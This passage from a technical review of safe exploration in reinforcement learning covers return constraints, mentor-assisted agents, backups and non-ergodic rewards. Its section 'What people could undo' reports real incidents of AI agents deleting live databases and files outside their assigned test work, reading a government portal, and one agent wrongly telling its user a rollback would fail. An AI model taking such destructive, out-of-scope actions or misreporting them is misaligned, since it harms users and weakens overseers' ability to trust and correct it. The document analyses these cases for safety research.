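The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and could see little more of the area. An exploration bonus draws the rover towards unseen terrain but does not account for the terrain that a fall would prevent it from seeing. The safety constraint ruled out routes that risked ending the exploration early, so the rover saw more despite having fewer routes to choose from. Safety constraints also increased the share of the map that agents explored in small random grid worlds. On Mars, a constraint of 0.98 based only on average transition probabilities did as badly as no constraint.

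Lower safety levels allowed the rover to explore more, but Moldovan and Abbeel report one figure per level for a single area, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The rover makes a new plan after every step, treating its current state as the new home, so its guarantee applies to each plan, not to the whole run. If 35 successive plans each carried an independent 2% risk of no return, the rover would have about an even chance of still being able to return to its starting point.

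### Growing a safe region

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) treats the safety of a state and the possibility of return as separate requirements. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state is safe if its safety value is at least a threshold *h*, and the agent can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits.

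The agent begins in a "safe seed", a set of states that it knows to be safe and can move between freely. It also knows that the safety value changes smoothly, by at most *L* per unit of distance. Suppose that one spot is at least 10 units above the threshold and *L* is 2 per metre. Every spot within 5 metres must then be safe too, even if the agent has never been there. In general, let *l*(*s′*) be the lower confidence limit for a state *s′* in the current safe region. A state *s* meets the safety requirement if

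$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h \quad \text{for some such } s',$$

where *d* is distance. Before the agent adds *s* to the region, it must also be able to reach *s* in one step from the region and return through states that meet the safety requirement.

The agent then measures the most uncertain state among those whose measurement could enlarge the region, and repeats the process. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe state, and it finds everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. Moldovan and Abbeel's method has no such guarantee of complete exploration.

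Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a smaller piece of Martian terrain with a hill that was too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. A baseline that checked only whether each move was safe never attempted a steep slope, but it soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target. Another baseline checked only whether the rover could return. Its transition model treated the terrain as flat and predicted a way back from everywhere, so the rover crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. SafeMDP stayed out of the crater and explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that did not look for measurements likely to enlarge the known safe region was also safe but explored much less in the same number of iterations.

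SafeMDP maps the whole region even if the agent only needs to cross it. To avoid this, *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces a goal-directed method called GoOSE. It keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe even in the worst case consistent with the data, and an optimistic set of states that might still prove safe. Any existing algorithm, including one that ignores safety, may propose a target from the optimistic set. The agent goes there only if the target is also in the pessimistic set. Otherwise it takes measurements in safe states until it has confirmed the target as safe or ruled it out.

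On 800 artificial maps, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. On maps of Mars, GoOSE found its first safe path with 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP.

Both methods assume that each action has one known result, but a real rover may skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to random transitions. In its finite-state version, the agent must have a guaranteed way back to the initial safe set that passes only through states it considers safe. The method still needs a safe starting set, a smooth safety function and known transition probabilities.

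### Practising somewhere safe

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, consider an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities. They compare it to a tightrope walker who practises a few feet above the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The agent starts with a safe set and knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but has to learn which ones lead to danger later. For example, a walker who has just lost balance hasn't hit the ground yet, but may have no safe action left.

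The designer supplies analogies between state-action pairs. An analogy α matches each possible next state of one pair with a next state of the other, and a number Δ limits how much their probabilities can differ:

$$\sum_{s'} \left| P(s'\mid s,a) - P(\alpha(s')\mid \tilde s,\tilde a) \right| \le \Delta .$$

If the two ropes are identical, Δ is zero, so every step on the low rope provides as much information about the high rope as a step on the high rope would.

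The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), first plans an optimistic route to reward. The agent follows this route only once it can show that the route is safe. Until then, it practises actions similar to those on the route, but stays inside its safe set. It adds an action to the set only when it knows every possible next state and has a safe way back from each one.

No finite number of trials can rule out an arbitrarily rare transition to a state the agent can't return from. The agent therefore needs to know a number τ such that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ. It can identify all possible next states once the margin of error in its estimated transition probabilities is below τ/2. In an MDP with three states, with τ = 0.01 and a 5% chance of error per confidence interval, Roderick and colleagues' formula requires about 383,000 practice steps for one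 action. Halving τ quadruples this number.

With high probability, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps on which it is clearly worse than the best *safe* policy is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/τ and the travel time between safe states, among other quantities. In experiments, ASE and the safe versions of other algorithms never entered an unsafe state. The ordinary algorithms did so many times, even though they could use the same analogies:

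| Algorithm | Unsafe states in a grid world | Unsafe states in a platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Mostly greedy, with some random actions | 915 | 768 |

### Reaching a target while avoiding danger

More recent work often describes return paths as a special case of a reach-avoid problem. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) defines the reach-avoid set as the states from which a system can reach a target region while avoiding an unsafe one. If the target is the safe seed, this is the set of states with a safe way back. If the agent can stay in the target region indefinitely, it can also stay indefinitely in the reach-avoid set, which is typically larger than the target region.

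When nobody can compute the set in advance, the agent may have to learn it. In *RECREG* (2026), the agent learns a recovery policy and uses it to estimate the region where its main policy can act safely. Outside that region, a "shield" replaces unsafe actions. As the recovery policy improves, the set of actions the shield allows approaches the largest set it can certify as safe within the risk limit. Early in training, however, the shield may allow unsafe actions, and the agent also knows least about how to recover. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely, much as Moldovan and Abbeel use a lower bound on the chance of return. Its algorithm converges to locally optimal policies, which may not be the best overall.

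A limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state may still permit frequent harm. Mazumdar and colleagues set this limit at 0.5 in their five-state simulation, and we can calculate from their transition probabilities that the optimal policy enters the unsafe state in about half of all episodes. The policy reaches the limit because the risky action earns more reward. Their guarantee also cannot show that an agent would avoid a trap, because they assume that the agent can leave every unsafe state.

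### What the agent has to know first

All these methods depend on knowledge from outside the agent's own exploration. Without a safe starting point, the first step could be fatal. The agent also needs some way to judge a place it has never visited:

| Method | Effects of actions | Knowledge the agent needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | uncertain | a belief that relates unseen states to observations |
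| SafeMDP and GoOSE | known, not random | a safe seed and a limit on how fast safety changes |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | random, with known probabilities | a safe starting set and a smooth safety function |
| ASE | random, with unknown probabilities | a safe set, immediate dangers, analogies and τ |

If this knowledge is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. In the example with a 5-metre safe distance, the agent would be safe only within 2.5 metres if the safety value could change twice as fast as assumed. At a sheer cliff edge, the smoothness assumption fails completely. The Mars tests of GoOSE used 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations to adjust the model for each map. The GoOSE paper suggests that these could come from satellite images in practice. The tests of SafeMDP and GoOSE used less cautious confidence limits than the theorems require, so their results do not directly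 confirm the formal guarantees.

### What a way back does not guarantee

A return constraint can keep an agent out of the best part of its environment. In Bartlett and Tewari's two-state example, the agent can move from a state with a reward of 0.9 per step to one with a reward of 1, but it cannot go back. An agent that must always be able to return stays in the first state and earns 100,000 less reward over a million steps. The constraint forbids the move even if the agent knows exactly where it leads.

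Roderick and colleagues call safe regions with no safe way back "true safe islands" and exclude them from the benchmark for ASE. A "false safe island" has a safe exit, but the agent has not yet shown that the exit is safe. If the agent enters too early, the island may contain nothing similar enough to the exit to practise on, so the agent may stay forever and miss much higher rewards elsewhere. To use true islands without getting stuck on false ones, the agent would have to check all possible ways back from every island, which Roderick and colleagues consider impractical in many settings.

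Some good regions remain out of reach even if the agent could return from them. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires every exploratory plan to end in the safe set under all dynamics the agent considers plausible. The paper acknowledges that the agent cannot discover safe policies disconnected from those it already knows, because it would first have to try policies that might be unsafe. For example, a rover may never find a safe valley if every pass into it looks too steep from a distance.

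Being able to return also does not undo the damage an agent does to others. If a household robot's state consists only of its position, it can knock over a vase, drive back to its charger and still satisfy Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint. If the state includes the vase, the robot cannot return to its home state after breaking it, so the constraint discourages the accident. But if the state also includes every scratch on the floor and all motor wear, almost any movement makes an exact return impossible, so the designer has to decide which changes matter.

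A separate safety function can cover some harm to others. Shinde and colleagues count broken objects and hazardous spills as safety problems, and apply their method to a robot that pushes unfamiliar objects. The function protects only what it measures. If it covers a vase but not the letters on the same table, the robot may spill water on the letters and still return to its charger.

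## Can outside help replace the assumption that mistakes are recoverable?

On its own, an agent at Field can learn where "dig" leads only by digging, but it could also ask a mentor who already knows. In the Heaven or Hell problem, no algorithm working alone can guarantee an expected regret below about *T*/2. If a mentor knows the right door, the agent needs to ask only one question, on the first step.

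The mentor doesn't have to explain anything. If the agent asks for help at Field and the mentor works, the agent learns that working is a reasonable choice there. It still doesn't know whether digging leads to the sealed Pit or to a treasure, but it can earn 0.8 per step without finding out.

An agent that asked at every step would match its mentor but never become independent. Plaut and colleagues therefore want both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than *T*.

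### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In their protocol, the agent observes its state and decides whether to ask. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action before choosing its own. It never observes rewards and knows nothing about the environment in advance, but it does know a class of policies that includes the mentor's policy π^m. Regret compares two separate runs from the same start:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s^{m}_t, \pi^{m}(s^{m}_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

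where $s^m_t$ is the state the mentor would have reached by step *t*. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is *T* − 1.

The environment may contain traps and infinitely many states, so the agent cannot ask once in every state. It has to apply an answer from one state in another. Plaut and colleagues make this possible by assuming **local generalisation**:

$$\left\| P\big(s,\pi^{m}(s)\big) - P\big(s,\pi^{m}(s')\big) \right\|_{TV} \le L\,\|s-s'\| .$$

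The left side compares two actions in state *s*: the one the mentor would take in *s* and the one the mentor would take in *s′*. If the states are close, the two actions must have similar results. With *L* = 0.1, using the mentor's action from a state 0.01 away changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.001.

Whether this assumption holds depends on how the designer describes the states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only the width would violate the assumption, and a better one would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to measure how far its current state is from earlier ones, but it does not need to know *L* or the full description.

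Local generalisation is not enough by itself, because the mentor's policy must also be simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of time steps *T* is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

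### Few mistakes, each with a small risk

The proof of the main theorem consists of three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. For example, let *T* = 1,000,000 and *L* = 0.1, and suppose the states are points in the unit square.

1. **Predicting the mentor.** Suppose that a learner who saw the mentor's answer after every step would mispredict it at most *d* = 10 times in total. An agent that asks at random on an average of *k* steps, and learns only from those, makes at most *dT*/*k* mistakes on average. With *k* = 100,000, that is 100 mistakes.
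2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** Any of these 100 mistakes could be fatal, so the agent adds a check. It follows its prediction only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a state within a distance ε, and otherwise it asks. Each wrong prediction then adds at most *L*ε to the risk of catastrophe. With ε = 0.01, the total added risk is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.
3. **Earning reward.** A fatal mistake costs at most 1 per step for the rest of the run. An added risk of 0.1 therefore costs at most about 0.1*T*, or 100,000.

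The agent needs both safeguards. Without the distance check, a single wrong prediction might kill it. With the check alone, it would copy any nearby answer and could make a mistake of size 0.001 on each of a million steps, which would make the bound on the total risk useless.

In the third reduction, "catastrophe" can mean entering any set of states that the mentor would have been less likely to enter. The agent does not know which sets are traps, but its behaviour depends only on the mentor's answers, so the risk bound holds for all these definitions at once.

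For the average regret to vanish, the total added risk must approach zero as *T* grows. In a state space with *n* dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) and *k* = *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), which gives the values in the example for *n* = 2. Their theorem then guarantees

$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\!\left(L\,d\;T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\log T\right), \qquad \text{questions} = O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \mathbb{E}[\text{diam}^{n}]\right)\right),$$

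where diam is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. A second version allows more complicated mentor policies if chance spreads the agent's states widely enough.

Both exponents are below 1, but close to it when *n* is large. Ignoring the other factors, the average regret per step falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps in one dimension, a million in two and 10²² in ten. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls equally slowly. Both fall slowly because covering an *n*-dimensional space with familiar points takes about 1/ε*ⁿ* of them. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes that every error is recoverable. The slow rate seems to come from the size of the space rather than from the traps. An agent that keeps entering new territory may never become independent, because diam grows with *T*.

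### Outperforming the mentor

Suppose the mentor always waits at Home, earning 0.5 per step. An agent that copies the mentor has zero regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure. It also cannot discover that working at Field would earn 0.8, because it never sees rewards.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that an agent can approach the optimum with the help of a mediocre advisor. When the agent delegates a step, the advisor acts in its place and the agent observes the result. The advisor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

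- It never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward.
- It takes some long-run optimal action with a probability above a fixed ε.

With the Pit sealed, one possible advisor never digs. At Home, it walks to Field on 1% of its steps. At Field, it works 1% of the time and otherwise returns to Home. This advisor earns about 0.49 per step but meets both conditions for any ε below 0.01.

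The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It regularly draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor. It also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, since otherwise a remote possibility of danger could make it delegate forever.

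This resolves the earlier dilemma of the treasure and the Pit. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. In one, digging uncovers treasure and the advisor digs 10% of the time. In the other, digging leads to the sealed Pit and the advisor never digs. Whenever the agent wants to dig, it delegates to the advisor instead. If the advisor digs, the agent knows that digging is safe. If the advisor does something else 44 times in a row, the probability of the treasure hypothesis falls below 1%, and an agent with a 1% threshold drops it and keeps working.

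Kosoy measures regret in discounted reward against the optimal policy from the initial state, so regret includes the full loss from falling into a trap. For a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, total regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) with high probability. The proof works because each delegation provides at least a certain amount of information on average, and there is only a limited amount to learn about which hypothesis is true.

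The result is theoretical. Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses *N*, roughly as *N*^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon must exceed about a trillion steps before the regret bound falls below the largest possible regret, even ignoring the bound's other factors. Plaut and colleagues add that updating beliefs over many possible environments is intractable without strong assumptions, and that Kosoy's result requires a finite number of states.

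### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for environments in which no situation need ever recur. It was their response to the theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor, who does not have to be close to optimal. To decide how often to defer, it considers periods of every length *m* under the mentor's control. For each length, it takes the information it expected to gain per step, multiplies this by a constant and caps the result at 1. It then averages over the *m* most recent starting points, counting any before the run began as zero. If *J*ₘ is this average, Mentee defers with probability

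$$\sum_{m\ge 1} \frac{J_m}{m(m+1)} .$$

The weights 1/(*m*(*m* + 1)) add up to 1 and are smaller for longer periods. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when the expected information gain from doing so is higher. On all other steps it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues proved that this probability tends to zero, because Mentee would otherwise gain an infinite amount of information when there is only a finite amount to learn. They also proved that, with probability 1, Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

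$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[\, V^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t}) \,\right] \ge 0 .$$

Both values start from Mentee's own history, so the comparison does not count past errors. If Mentee is already in the sealed Pit, the mentor's value there is 0 too. Mentee can also fall in when it is not exploring. For example, if it gave 90% probability to a treasure under Field and 10% to the sealed Pit, it would dig whenever it did not defer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee makes exploration safe but not the agent as a whole.

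Mentee was the fourth agent in the grid-world experiment described earlier. It did better than the three agents that explored by themselves because they eventually fell into traps that its mentor knew how to avoid. Mentee also earned more reward than the mentor, which moved at random apart from avoiding traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps, averaged over 20 runs. These results are encouraging, but the grid was small and the mentor never made a fatal mistake.

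### Trial runs and rescues

A helper can also provide predictions instead of advice. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner specifies a policy and receives a roll-out, a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy. An agent at Field could request a roll-out of "dig, then keep climbing" and see the result without falling in. The helper needs a way to produce accurate roll-outs, such as a good simulator, but doesn't need to know what the agent should do.

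In a large class of multichain MDPs, the algorithm achieves "active regret", as Maillard and colleagues call it, of order √*T* with only about log *T* roll-out transitions. It did better than R-max and UCRL in illustrative grid worlds. However, Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that the bounds depend on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of roll-outs therefore grow linearly with *T*.

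A roll-out also shows only what happens before it ends. If the simulated agent tries to climb out 300 times and fails each time, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of escape is below 0.01 per attempt, but we cannot tell whether escape is impossible or would just take more attempts.

Robot learning offers a third kind of help, in which someone frees an agent that is stuck. Without automatic restarts, a person would normally have to watch the robot throughout training. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states it cannot leave by itself, and asks for an intervention if it enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks with unknown irreversible states, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than earlier methods. These states are irreversible only without help, because the intervention gives the agent a way out, much like the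 action that returns an agent to its start in the work of Tarbouriech and colleagues. The approach still assumes that an intervention can undo the mistake, which is possible if a robot has fallen over but not if it has been destroyed.

### What the helper must provide

The table shows the order of each guarantee for a run, or a discounted horizon, of a million steps, leaving out all other factors.

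| Method | What the helper must do | Regret | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, *n* = 2 | follow a learnable policy that generalises locally | 100,000 | 100,000 questions |
| Kosoy | avoid every trap and sometimes act optimally | 32,000 | 32 delegations |
| Maillard and colleagues | produce roll-outs of the learner's policies | 1,000 | 14 transitions |
| Cohen and colleagues | explore without causing disaster | no rate | no rate, but the share of steps tends to zero |

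A method with smaller numbers is not necessarily better, because each method has a different benchmark and relies on different assumptions. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help far more often than Kosoy's, partly because it starts without a list of possible environments.

All the methods that prevent an irrecoverable mistake require help to arrive before the agent makes it. In Plaut and colleagues' protocol, the state does not change while the agent waits for an answer. A supervising surgeon may have time to take over an operation, but a driver asked for help a second before a crash does not. The agent must also recognise that it needs to ask. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption of exact distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem.

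The guarantees do not ensure that an agent is safer than its mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error per step has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's performance, so an agent that dies just as often has no regret.

In Kosoy's method, even a harmless slip by the advisor could be dangerous. Suppose digging is fatal only 1% of the time, and the advisor, who is supposed never to dig, does so once by mistake and survives. The agent then rules out every hypothesis in which the advisor never digs, including the one that describes the danger correctly. If digging is safe and profitable under the remaining hypotheses, the agent will keep digging until it dies.

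A mentor also cannot warn of dangers that nobody knows about. If no advisor would ever risk digging, Kosoy's agent will not find the treasure, because the guarantee requires an advisor who sometimes takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents without a mentor might learn caution from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, as a person might after food poisoning. Their present model does not cover this kind of learning.

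## Is the real world close enough to a communicating environment?

An agent needs a mentor less if someone can repair its mistakes. This is often possible in software, where companies keep backups, a failed task can start again from the same files, and an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of a system) can damage only the copy. Outside software, people can make up for many losses with enough time and money.

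A backup can turn an environment with traps into a communicating one. Suppose an operator can return the agent from any state to a saved state *s*₀ in at most *k* steps on average, and the agent can reach every other state from there. Any journey can then go by way of *s*₀, so

$$D \le k + \max_{s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\,T(s' \mid \pi, s_0)\,\right].$$

If the agent can't climb out of the Pit but an operator carries it Home after 100 steps, the diameter is 101, the same as when each climb had a 1% chance of success.

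But a backup restores only what somebody has saved. It cannot repair a crashed helicopter or bring back a person who has died. It does not help with leaked data either, because a leak creates new copies and nobody can be sure of having found them all.

Restoring files also does not return the world to exactly the state it was in before. E3, R-max and UCRL2 learn by returning to the same state many times, but no real situation recurs in every detail. A designer can group similar situations into one state, so that "the database is running" recurs every day, but the effects of an action may then depend on something the description leaves out, such as whether last night's backup worked.

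### What people could undo

Recent accidents with AI agents provide evidence for both sides. In April 2026, an agent built on the coding tool Cursor was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. To fix a problem with its login details, the agent deleted a storage volume that held the company's live database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. The hosting company, Railway, restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive hearing from PocketOS.

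Only Railway could reverse the deletion. Writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all its customers. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used an older interface that deleted the volume immediately and made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

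Less than two weeks earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command, apparently without an AI agent. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway could recover the data, and an employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Whether a state is a trap can therefore depend on who is willing and able to help.

Two other owners got their files back. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a page-renumbering task. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the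 files survived only because Dropbox kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach.

Other losses were at least partly permanent. In November 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a photographer's entire D drive. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) calls the data loss irreversible, but an article in the AI Incident Database adds that the photographer had most of the files on another drive. When Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). The producers of the Swedish television show *The Challenge* reportedly lost a full season to an AI agent. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts their loss at "hundreds of days" of production work. If the raw footage survives, the producers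 can edit the season again, but they have had to postpone the premiere.

Reading data is harder to undo than deleting it. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models gained access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or seen patient records. Experts disagree about whether this was a hack. Martin (2026) found in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's own code directed visitors to an entrance that required no login.

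The portal's operators can close that entrance and delete the test file, but they cannot undo the agent's reading of the files. If the files had contained patient records, no repair would have made them private again.

Damage also can't be repaired until someone notices it. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the breach 83 days after it happened, and many recovery options expire sooner than that. For example, Replit gives customers on one plan seven days of history for a live database, according to its *Data recovery* page. If nobody noticed a deletion until the eighth day, the customer could no longer use that history to undo it.

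These cases show how the usual protections fail, but not how often agents cause permanent damage, since journalists favour dramatic stories and companies may not disclose their accidents. Sandboxes did not help when agents left them or misjudged where they were. The agents at PocketOS and Replit were supposed to be doing test or development work, and Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system. Cross describes a fourth case, from September 2026, in which an agent told to change only a test copy deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds.

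Backups worked best when the agent could not change or delete them. An agent that is also allowed to delete the backups can remove its own means of recovery. Agents also misjudged whether they could return to an earlier state, which is a problem for any method that lets an agent enter only states from which it expects to be able to return.

### A way back that takes 30 days

Even if people can repair every mistake, a regret guarantee may take too long to become useful. Suppose an agent acts once a second and its worst mistake takes 30 days to repair, so *D* is about 2.6 million steps. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, and ignoring constants, a regret bound of √(*DSAT*) falls below *T* only after *DSA* steps, which is about 26 billion steps or 820 years.

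A slower agent would wait just as long. If it acted once an hour, the diameter would be only 720 steps, but each step would last 3,600 times as long. In both cases, the agent waits 30 days for each of the 10,000 state-action pairs.

UCRL2's proved regret bound, constants included, would take more than 10¹⁷ years to fall below *T*. A better algorithm can remove only part of this delay. The lower bound of Zamir and colleagues implies that, for every algorithm, there is an environment with these values of *S*, *A* and *D* in which regret is at least *T*/4 throughout the first 25 years.

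A thousand states is a small number, since ten yes-or-no facts about a system are enough to distinguish 1,024. Each further fact doubles both the number of states and the wait. Riemer and colleagues found that mixing times also tend to grow with the size of the environment.

The wait can be shorter if the agent applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so that it does not have to study all 10,000 pairs separately. It can also be shorter if the agent keeps collecting reward during the repair, because the best bounds depend on the bias span *H* instead of *D*. If a repair reduced the agent's usual reward by only 1% for 30 days, *H* would be about 26,000, and √(*HSAT*) would fall below *T* after about eight years.

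### Quasi-traps

Kosoy calls a reversible mistake that loses a lot of reward a quasi-trap, because over a short enough period it is as bad as a trap. With *p* = 0.001, a single dig loses about 800 units of reward. That is a small loss for an agent with a million steps ahead of it, but an agent with 1,000 steps loses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

Kosoy objects that when a guarantee depends on the diameter, the bias span or the mixing time, the worst possible mistake determines the whole guarantee. The figure of 820 years comes from assuming that each of the 10,000 state-action pairs could set the agent back 30 days. If only one pair did, and the others set it back a minute each, an agent that tried every pair once would lose about 37 days in total. If it knew enough to avoid the 30-day pair, it would lose about a week.

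A bound that reflected this would depend on how many serious mistakes the agent could make, not only on how bad the worst one is. Kosoy suggests measuring these mistakes as departures from the optimal trajectory, the path an ideal agent would take. For example, a van driver on a one-way journey doesn't need to return to the starting point, but must be able to get back to the route after a wrong turn. Similarly, a company cannot return to last year, but after a setback it may still get back to roughly where it would have been.

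This makes the question about the real world less demanding. We can ask how many departures from a good path are irreversible or slow to repair, rather than whether an agent can travel between all possible states. A canyon that takes a year to climb out of makes the diameter at least a year, even if it is far from anywhere the agent needs to go. It would not affect a bound of this kind unless the agent had some reason to go near it.

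The agent still has to recognise serious mistakes before it makes them. In Kosoy's proposal, each hypothesis about the environment comes with a list of actions that would be safe if the hypothesis were true, including at least one optimal action in every state. The agent starts with actions that are on every list. As its observations rule out hypotheses, it can also try any other actions that are on all the remaining lists, so its options may grow.

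For example, suppose digging at Field leads either to a treasure or to the sealed Pit, and flecks of gold turn up during work only if there is a treasure. Working is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent works. One fleck rules out the Pit, and the agent then knows that digging is safe. If working gave no evidence about what was underground, the agent would never dig.

The approach combines optimism about minor mistakes with pessimism about serious ones. Kosoy expects it to lead to stronger regret bounds, but has left open what those bounds would be. The approach also relies on prior knowledge, since someone has to supply the hypotheses and the lists of safe actions.

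### Ruin without a trap

An agent can also lose almost everything in an environment where every loss is reversible. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use "ergodic" in a different sense, to describe rewards instead of states. A reward process is ergodic if the average over time in one endless run equals the average over many runs at a single step. If these averages differ, a policy that does well on average across runs may be bad for almost every individual agent.

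Their first example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, so a designer who looked only at single trips would choose the direct one. A robot that always took the direct route would make 99 successful deliveries on average before being destroyed, earning 8,910 points. On the safe route, it would pass that total on its 112th trip and keep earning.

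The robot's problem, however, is an ordinary trap, and comparing expected rewards gives the right answer if we look far enough ahead. The direct route has the higher expected total points for about the first 1,900 steps because its trips are shorter, but the safe route has the higher total after that. The gain, which most of the regret bounds above use, is 0 for the direct route and 4 points per step for the safe one.

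Their coin-toss game separates the two problems more clearly. An agent starts with a wealth of 100 and chooses what fraction of its wealth to bet each round. Heads adds 50% to the stake and tails removes 40%. If the agent bets everything each round, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round, but one win and one loss multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 13,150, while the median is about 0.52. A few extremely lucky runs account for nearly all of the average.

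An agent can recover from any loss in this game. If it bet only a quarter of its wealth, it would typically grow its wealth by 0.6% per round, so it could get from 0.52 back to 100 in about 850 rounds. An agent that maximises expected wealth does badly because it bets too much and percentage losses compound. Baumann and colleagues point out that average-reward methods do not fix this, because they also maximise an expectation. Agents trained with PPO also ended up with less than they started with, but they learned to win after the researchers applied a suitable transformation to the accumulated reward. For percentage growth, the logarithm is suitable.

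An environment can also have ergodic rewards without being communicating. For example, an agent in one of two sealed rooms can never reach the other, but its rewards are ergodic if both rooms give exactly 1 per step. Traps and non-ergodic rewards are therefore separate dangers, and a backup protects only against traps. A business that could recover from any single loss might still shrink to almost nothing if it kept risking too much at once.

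Baumann and colleagues also do not require that an agent can travel between all states. In their view, an agent can converge quickly to the optimal policy if every state is "escapable", meaning that the agent can leave it and reach the states where the best policy operates. The sealed Pit and the destroyed robot fail even this weaker test. Baumann and colleagues add that a stable environment can seem to change if it is too complex for the agent to model, or if other agents in it are learning. Railway, for instance, has since added a 48-hour delay to the command that deleted PocketOS's data, so what the command did in April no longer predicts what it does now.

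### Agents that learn before deployment

Most of today's deployed agents are language models that finish most of their learning before anyone uses them. While they work, they do not normally update their weights, count visits to states or receive bonuses for novelty. Because they do not learn the way UCRL2 does, its theorem does not guarantee that they will do well in a communicating environment or imply that they will seek out untried actions.

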